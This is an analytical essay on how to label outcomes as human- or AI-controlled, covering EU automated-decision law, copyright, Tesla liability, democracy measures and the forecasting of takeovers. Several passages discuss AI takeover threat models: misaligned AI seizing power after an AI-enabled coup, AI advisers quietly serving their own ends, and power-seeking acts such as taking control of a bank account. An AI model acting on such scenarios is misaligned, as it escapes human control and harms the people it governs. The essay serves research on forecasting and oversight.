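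If assessors drew the line at "severe", they would label hardly any conversations "AI", but if they drew it at "moderate", they would give that label to about one in twelve conversations about relationships. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality.

In a test against human ratings, more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is good agreement on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can reverse a binary verdict. Suppose 990 of 1,000 conversations are mild and 10 are moderate, and the model wrongly rates 2 percent of the mild ones as moderate. If moderate conversations are labeled "AI", about 20 get that label by mistake and at most 10 get it correctly. Most of the "AI" labels would be wrong, even though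 the model rated almost every conversation correctly.

The study did find some people whose disempowerment was actual, not just potential. Some sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.048 percent. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never come back and say so.

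### How the law copes

Researchers can publish all four levels and let readers choose a cutoff. Courts and public offices usually have to reach a verdict, but they don't always need a single one for the whole outcome.

With some exceptions, the European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Taken literally, "solely" would let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. Europe's data protection authorities have therefore said that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

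In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered how the EU's rule on automated decisions applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the bank made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which understood it, would not have counted as making a decision.

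This was a sensible way to close the gap, but the new test is no more precise than the old one. The Court didn't give a percentage, so it is unclear whether a leader who follows her AI 90 percent of the time draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting this part of the law, but its draft kept the words "based solely".

The US Copyright Office instead considers the parts of a work separately. Its January 2025 report confirmed that copyright protects only what a human author contributed. When an artist wrote a comic book and had an AI system generate the pictures, the Office had already registered her text and her arrangement of the pages, but not the pictures. Labeling the whole book "human" or "AI" would have lost that distinction. A federal appeals court upheld the basic requirement of a human author in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review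 that decision a year later.

Even when a work is divided into parts, assessors must still decide whether each part is human or AI. The US Copyright Office says that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over what the AI produces. In 2023 it refused to register a picture whose maker said he had revised his prompts at least 624 times, because he would not give up his claim to the AI-generated parts. His prompts may have given him a fair amount of control over how the picture looked, but the Office had to either register those parts or refuse them.

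The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could divide fault by percentage. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

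The jury was dividing fault, not control, and it assigned the 33 percent to Tesla, which designed and marketed Autopilot, rather than to Autopilot itself. Even here, the jurors had to decide yes or no whether Tesla was liable at all before they could use percentages.

### Is a yes-or-no measure ever better?

In a long dispute about how to measure democracy, some political scientists have argued that a binary label can be a better measure than a graded scale.

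In *Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited* (2010), José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland argue for sorting countries into two groups, democracies and dictatorships. A country is a democracy if voters elect its legislature, voters or the legislature elect its chief executive, more than one party competes, and power has changed hands under the same electoral rules. Other researchers can check each of these conditions. On a graded index, a country can get a middling score in many ways, such as by having fair elections and a censored press or the reverse. This makes it hard to say what a middling score or a one-point rise means.

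Zachary Elkins had tested the alternatives in *Gradations of Democracy?* (2000) and concluded that graded measures were more valid and more reliable. We would expect this from Cohen's result if the scores measure something real. In *Democracy and Dichotomies* (1999), David Collier and Robert Adcock argued that the choice should depend on the researcher's purpose. Someone who studies when dictatorships fall, for example, needs to be able to say that one has fallen.

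A clear rule can force researchers to classify a case they can't judge, as it did with Botswana. The country had held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966, but the same party always won. Cheibub and his colleagues couldn't tell whether that party would have given up power if it had lost, so they classified Botswana as a dictatorship. In 2024 the party lost and handed over power. Their method now allows researchers to reclassify earlier years as democratic, although nothing about those years has changed. Cheibub and his colleagues did mark doubtful cases like Botswana in their data, so other researchers could treat them differently.

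Their complaint about graded scores is a strong one when the scores measure control. The leader's share of her government's decisions was 0.47 on one formula and 0.73 on another. If a ministry asked its officials to rate human control from 0 to 100, the numbers might reflect each official's mood more than the decisions. The ministry could learn more from a yes-or-no question with a checkable answer, such as whether anyone opened the file before the licence went out. Cohen calculated the loss from splitting a good scale, and the loss is much smaller when the scale is bad.

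Having only two possible answers is also useful when someone has to act. An official either has a duty to read a file or doesn't, an alarm either goes off or stays silent, and a law can't make it 60 percent forbidden for an AI to issue export licences. Without a line between the two answers, people can't know beforehand what the law requires of them.

A line set in advance may be most valuable when people lose control gradually. If a cabinet has promised to hand over no more than 300 matters, the opposition can hold it to that promise when it hands over the 301st. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the policy and METR's findings that the company seems to have already crossed it. If the policy had used only a scale, she could have said that development had sped up, but not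 that the company had reached a point it had named beforehand.

### Drawing a defensible line

A ministry that wants assessors to answer "human" or "AI" should first say what it will use the answer for. Suppose it wants to know when parliament should review the leader's export licences. If leaving her in charge after she has lost control would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary review, parliament should order a review whenever the chance that she has lost control is above 10 percent. If the ministry will use the answer to decide whether to dismiss her, it should demand much stronger evidence. The same facts can therefore justify different answers for different purposes, so it would be a mistake to copy an answer from one file into another.

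The ministry also has to name its test, because even careful definitions can give opposite answers. Chin and colleagues count only what a system would actually do. Oberman measures a person's power by what she could still secure if her adviser gave the worst possible advice, whether or not it ever would. Suppose the leader relies heavily on an AI that always advises her well. She may be in control by Chin and colleagues' standard, but by Oberman's she has lost power with every increase in her reliance. Writing "in control" on a form is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which test the assessor used.

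If the ministry keeps the evidence behind each label, others can later apply a different cutoff between "human" and "AI". It should record how many bad recommendations the leader caught, how many she missed, and what happened in tests with a tampered AI. Separate evidence for each task would be even better. Epoch AI suggests that companies could sort their records of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". An AI that does nearly all of the coding and none of the deciding has a very different role from one that does half of each, though both might get the same overall score.

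Keeping evidence doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

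The form should also have a third box for "undetermined". An assessor can use the supervaluationists' rule and tick "human" or "AI" only when every reasonable version of the stated test gives that answer. When the versions give different answers, or the records are missing, she ticks "undetermined".

She should also write down why she ticked it, so the ministry knows whether to look for records, choose between versions of the test, or accept that the case is borderline.

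Officials could abuse the third box, "undetermined", to avoid awkward answers. The ministry can make this less tempting by deciding in advance what follows from that answer. For the export licences, it could order the same parliamentary review as it would for "AI", since a needless review does much less harm than a missed loss of control. The leader would then gain nothing from leaving the matter in doubt. Parliament would still get a clear instruction, and nobody would have to record a doubtful case as certain.

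## How should forecasts count outcomes that fit neither label?

Unlike an assessor, who can look at what happened, a forecaster has to give probabilities for outcomes that may never happen, often without knowing how anyone would classify them.

Suppose Nadia and Omar are forecasting whether anyone, human or AI, will seize power over a large country by 2050. They agree about what could happen and assign the same probabilities: 10 percent to a seizure that people clearly control, 10 percent to one that AI clearly controls, 15 percent to a hybrid, and 65 percent to no seizure. In a typical hybrid, a general overthrows the government with the help of AI systems and then finds that he can't govern without them.

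A survey asks them for the chance of a "human takeover" and the chance of an "AI takeover". Nadia counts hybrids as human takeovers because a person started them, so she answers 25 percent for human and 10 percent for AI. Omar counts them as AI takeovers because the general would fall within weeks without his AI, so he answers 10 percent for human and 25 percent for AI. Readers would conclude that Nadia mainly fears dictators and Omar mainly fears AI. A foundation might fund work against coups because of her answers, or work on AI safety because of his, even though they agree about the future.

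Their answers at least add up to the right total. Other forecasters might treat the two questions separately and count a hybrid under both, or under neither.

| Where the forecaster puts hybrids | Human takeover | AI takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under "human" (Nadia) | 25 percent | 10 percent | 35 percent |
| Under "AI" (Omar) | 10 percent | 25 percent | 35 percent |
| Under both | 25 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
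| Under neither | 10 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent |

All four forecasters believe the chance of a seizure is 35 percent. A survey's total might fall from 50 to 20 percent between one year and the next only because people had started to read the questions differently. Averaging doesn't help much either. If half the forecasters answer like Nadia and half like Omar, both averages are 17.5 percent, and the spread from 10 to 25 looks like a real dispute.

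### Forecasting the judge

Forecasting tournaments often score people by squared error. They subtract the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", from the forecast and square the result. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a hybrid happens and the judge rules it an AI takeover. On the AI question, Nadia's error is 0.90, so she scores 0.81. Omar's error is 0.75, so he scores 0.56. He looks like the better forecaster, though they believed the same things. If the judge had ruled it a human takeover, Nadia would have scored 0.01 on the AI question and Omar 0.06, and she would have looked better.

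A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance to a clear AI takeover and 15 percent to a hybrid. If she thinks the judge would call four out of five hybrids AI takeovers, her best answer to the AI question is 10 percent plus four-fifths of 15 percent, or 22 percent. If a new judge would do so for only one hybrid in five, her best answer drops to 13 percent. The drop comes entirely from the change of judge, so it isn't good news about AI.

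Some questions about AI have no obvious way to be settled. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) marks which of its proposed questions might be impossible or too difficult to resolve. It proposes a "resolution council", a group that would use its own judgement when no other source could provide an answer. *Long list of AI questions* adds that such a council would have to be willing to make the effort.

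A council would guarantee Nadia and Omar a ruling, but they would still be forecasting its members' opinions. The council could reduce this problem by ruling on about ten invented hybrids before the forecasting starts. Nadia and Omar would then know which label the general gets, and most of their apparent disagreement would disappear.

### Classifying a ruler who depends on AI

To see how far published wording settles such cases, suppose the general chooses his country's aims and leaves almost everything else to AI. The AI plans the budget, commands the drones and briefs him on what his ministers are doing. He can refuse any of its plans, but he has no other way to govern.

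*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is about a small number of people gaining the power to make all the important decisions. Under its definition, some humans hold power even in the extreme case. If the general goes on to dominate the world, his case would therefore probably count as human power concentration. But the definition doesn't specify how much he must decide for himself to count as holding power. Hadshar acknowledges in a note that there is no "clean distinction" between human and AI power concentration, and that many scenarios will involve some of both.

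One of her scenarios shows how hard it can be to tell human control from AI control. A council of officials and executives oversees all AI development in the United States. The executives' AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. The executives get what they want, so some humans are in control, though the other members are not. If the AI systems began to serve their own ends instead, the council's meetings might look the same.

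Hadshar also points out that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. No living person would then need to hold power, although the dictator's wishes would still shape every decision. On Chin and colleagues' account, the dictator wouldn't be in control, because someone in control must be able to replace goals that fail.

The general's coup fits the subtitle of *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, which is "How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power". But someone commenting on the report argues that anyone who attempted this would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the person would have to trust the systems to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time. A coup could therefore start under human control and end under AI control. The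 answer to who seized power might differ from the answer to who held it a year later, so forecasters need to know which date matters.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the phrase "loss of control" to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Governing without AI would certainly be "extremely costly" for the general. But he can refuse the AI's plans, so someone could argue that it still operates under his control. The definition leaves open whether a right to refuse is enough when he can't realistically use it.

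The previous year's report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), required "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose the general could replace his AI with trained officials in five years, at the cost of half the economy. That is a fairly clear path, so his case may not meet the earlier definition. If his AI operates outside anyone's control, his case meets the new one. A forecaster who followed the wording closely would have to raise her estimate even if she had learned nothing new about AI.

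The 2025 report also described "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competitive pressure. The general fits this description well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes this category too, but it defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. If the developers of the general's AI can still steer it, they haven't lost control by this definition, and they may be running his country through him.

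The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The general can direct his AI, but can't shut it down without losing the country. The wording leaves unclear whether losing one of these abilities is enough to count as losing control, and whether he must have them himself or the developers could have them instead.

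Stix and colleagues also quote a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its definition of loss of control includes cases where an AI system deviates from rules established by its "designers or operators". Suppose the general's AI obeyed him throughout the coup, but broke its designers' rule against helping to overthrow governments. The coup would be a loss of control under the bill and, in most people's view, a human takeover. Anyone who added a forecast of human takeover to a forecast of loss of control would count it twice.

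### A third category or a range

The simplest remedy is to give hybrids their own category. Nadia and Omar would then both report 10 percent for human, 15 for hybrid and 10 for AI. They would get the same score whatever happened, and anyone could add up the three numbers to get 35.

Some researchers already use a category like this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts the sources of risk into humans, AI, and a "combination of humans and AI". It also mentions an earlier scheme that distinguishes human agency, AI agency, a relationship between the two, many agents, and no agency at all.

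The drawback of a third category is that it has two borders, and forecasters may draw both differently. If Nadia were stricter than Omar about what counts as "clearly" human or AI, she might report 6, 23 and 6 percent while he reported 10, 15 and 10. They would again seem to disagree when they didn't. But each total would still be 35 percent, as long as they both put each possible seizure in exactly one category.

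Forecasters could also report a range from "clearly" to "arguably". Nadia and Omar would both give a 10 to 25 percent chance of an AI takeover, and the same range for a human takeover. The lower figure covers only seizures that count as AI takeovers on every reasonable reading of the phrase, and the higher figure covers all those that count on at least one reading. This is close to how supervaluationists treat vague words.

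A range can preserve a distinction that a single hybrid category loses. Suppose that in a third of the hybrids, or 5 percentage points, AI clearly isn't in control, but it is debatable whether the general is or nobody is. The range for a human takeover is still 10 to 25 percent, but the range for an AI takeover narrows to 10 to 20 percent.

Nadia may be quite sure of her forecast and say "10 to 25 percent" only because the answer depends on what we call an AI takeover, but many readers would think she isn't sure how likely one is. Some readers would also add the two upper figures and get 50. Forecasters who use ranges should therefore publish the total separately. For scoring, a tournament can treat "clearly" and "arguably" as two questions, though someone still has to decide what is arguable.

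### Asking about things people can check

Forecasters could avoid the word "control" and ask about the facts that make us doubt who has it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Forecasters could ask about each of these. For example, if the general orders the release of a particular prisoner against the AI's advice, will the prisoner be free within a week?

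Nadia and Omar can answer this without agreeing on what a takeover is. But the general may never disagree with his AI about a prisoner, and then nobody would find out whether he could overrule it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a proposal for a similar problem in organisations, "reliance drills" that monitor whether employees rely on AI too much. A government could likewise test once a year whether its leader's orders still take effect when the AI advises against them, though a dictator would probably not let anyone publish the results.

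Forecasters have tried questions about observable events. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is a slightly edited version of a question from a Forecasting Research Institute study. The answer is "yes" if credible sources report that developers have tried to disable or destroy one of their AI systems after it showed "power-seeking" behaviour. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Qualifying behaviours include acquiring a large amount of computing power and taking control of a bank account. By October 2024, 12 people had answered Metaculus' version, and their combined forecast was 70 percent.

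This question would be much easier to settle than one about who controls a country. But the answer depends on how developers react as well as on what AI does. If an AI system seized power so skilfully that nobody tried to stop it, the answer could be "no". The listed behaviours must also be autonomous, so a hybrid can still be hard to classify. If the general told his AI to raise money and it decided to take over a bank account, someone would have to judge whether it acted autonomously.

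It can also help to ask about an organisation instead of whoever controls it. The Metaculus user will_aldred does this in *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In November 2025, the forecast from 59 people was 6 percent. In principle, they don't have to decide whether the company's executives or its AI systems would command its forces. A reader who wants to know that will need a second question.

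No single checkable fact can replace the original question, because the general might be able to free a prisoner but not dismiss the AI. A survey could ask about both powers, but separate answers wouldn't show how often they go together. The survey should first ask how likely a seizure of power is and then, assuming one has happened, how likely each combination of answers is.

### Grading the outcome

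We could also ask how bad an outcome is and how hard it would be to undo, without asking who controlled it. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three degrees by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great harm and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" one is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

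They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then placed these on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This line comes from a threshold that the US government had used for national-level cyberattacks, adjusted for inflation. Every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points.

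Scoring severity and persistence separately is a good idea, but Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of damage for both. Each scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, so the graph can't distinguish a severe but brief harm from a mild but permanent change. They admit that economic damage may not be a perfect measure and suggest that others might use health or wellbeing instead.

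Economic damage is a particularly poor measure for hybrids. In Hadshar's scenario, the American economy triples while a few executives and their AI systems gain control of the council. The harm is that nearly everyone else loses their say, which a formula based on economic losses would miss. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. A scale for hybrids could instead grade severity by how many people have lost their political influence, and persistence by how many years it would take to restore it.

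A government also can't use grades to decide whether to guard against ambitious generals or unsafe AI. Some questions that appear to be only about severity also depend on how we classify the cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 percent. In December 2024 the forecast was 45 percent. If a dictator used AI weapons to kill that many people in a war, we would know how severe it was but might disagree about whether it was an AI catastrophe.

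A survey can combine these remedies. It should first ask for the chance of any seizure of power, regardless of who ends up in control, and then ask respondents to divide that chance among human, hybrid and AI control, with a few invented cases to show where each category begins and ends. If there is time for more, questions about what the ruler could still reverse would be more useful than a scale of economic damage.

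### Would everything end up in the middle?

A critic might say that forecasters who hadn't thought much about takeovers could use the hybrid category as a default and put the whole 35 percent there. The category would also contain very different cases, such as a general who depends on his AI, a council that executives steer through its AI advisers, and a dead dictator whose AI still carries out his wishes.

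Forecasters already put outcomes that fit neither label under one of the two. Nadia counts them as "human" and Omar counts them as "AI", and nobody reading their forecasts can tell. If a survey offered a hybrid category and found that most of the probability was there, we would at least know that the other two categories described a minority of the futures people expect. The survey could then divide the hybrid category further.

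The critic is right that "neither of the above" would be a bad definition of a hybrid, which should have to meet its own conditions. For instance, a survey could require that a living person's orders still decide some major matters, and that this person couldn't replace the AI within a year. The general would qualify, but the dead dictator wouldn't, so the survey would need to specify how to classify his case.

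Forecasters also shouldn't use the hybrid category to express doubt about which label applies. Suppose Priya puts the chance of a seizure at 35 percent and is sure it would be clearly human or clearly AI, but has no idea which. She should report 17.5 percent for each and 0 for a hybrid. If she puts all 35 percent under "hybrid" and a clear AI takeover follows, her score on the AI question is 1, the worst possible. With 17.5 percent, it would have been 0.68.

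Scoring alone won't keep forecasters honest, because a seizure of power may happen only once or never, and whoever seizes power may block the tournament's payouts. The survey should therefore ask forecasters to describe the hybrid outcome they consider most likely. Forecasters who can describe one, such as a general seizing power with drones, have probably thought about the category, while those who leave the space blank may just have been unsure.
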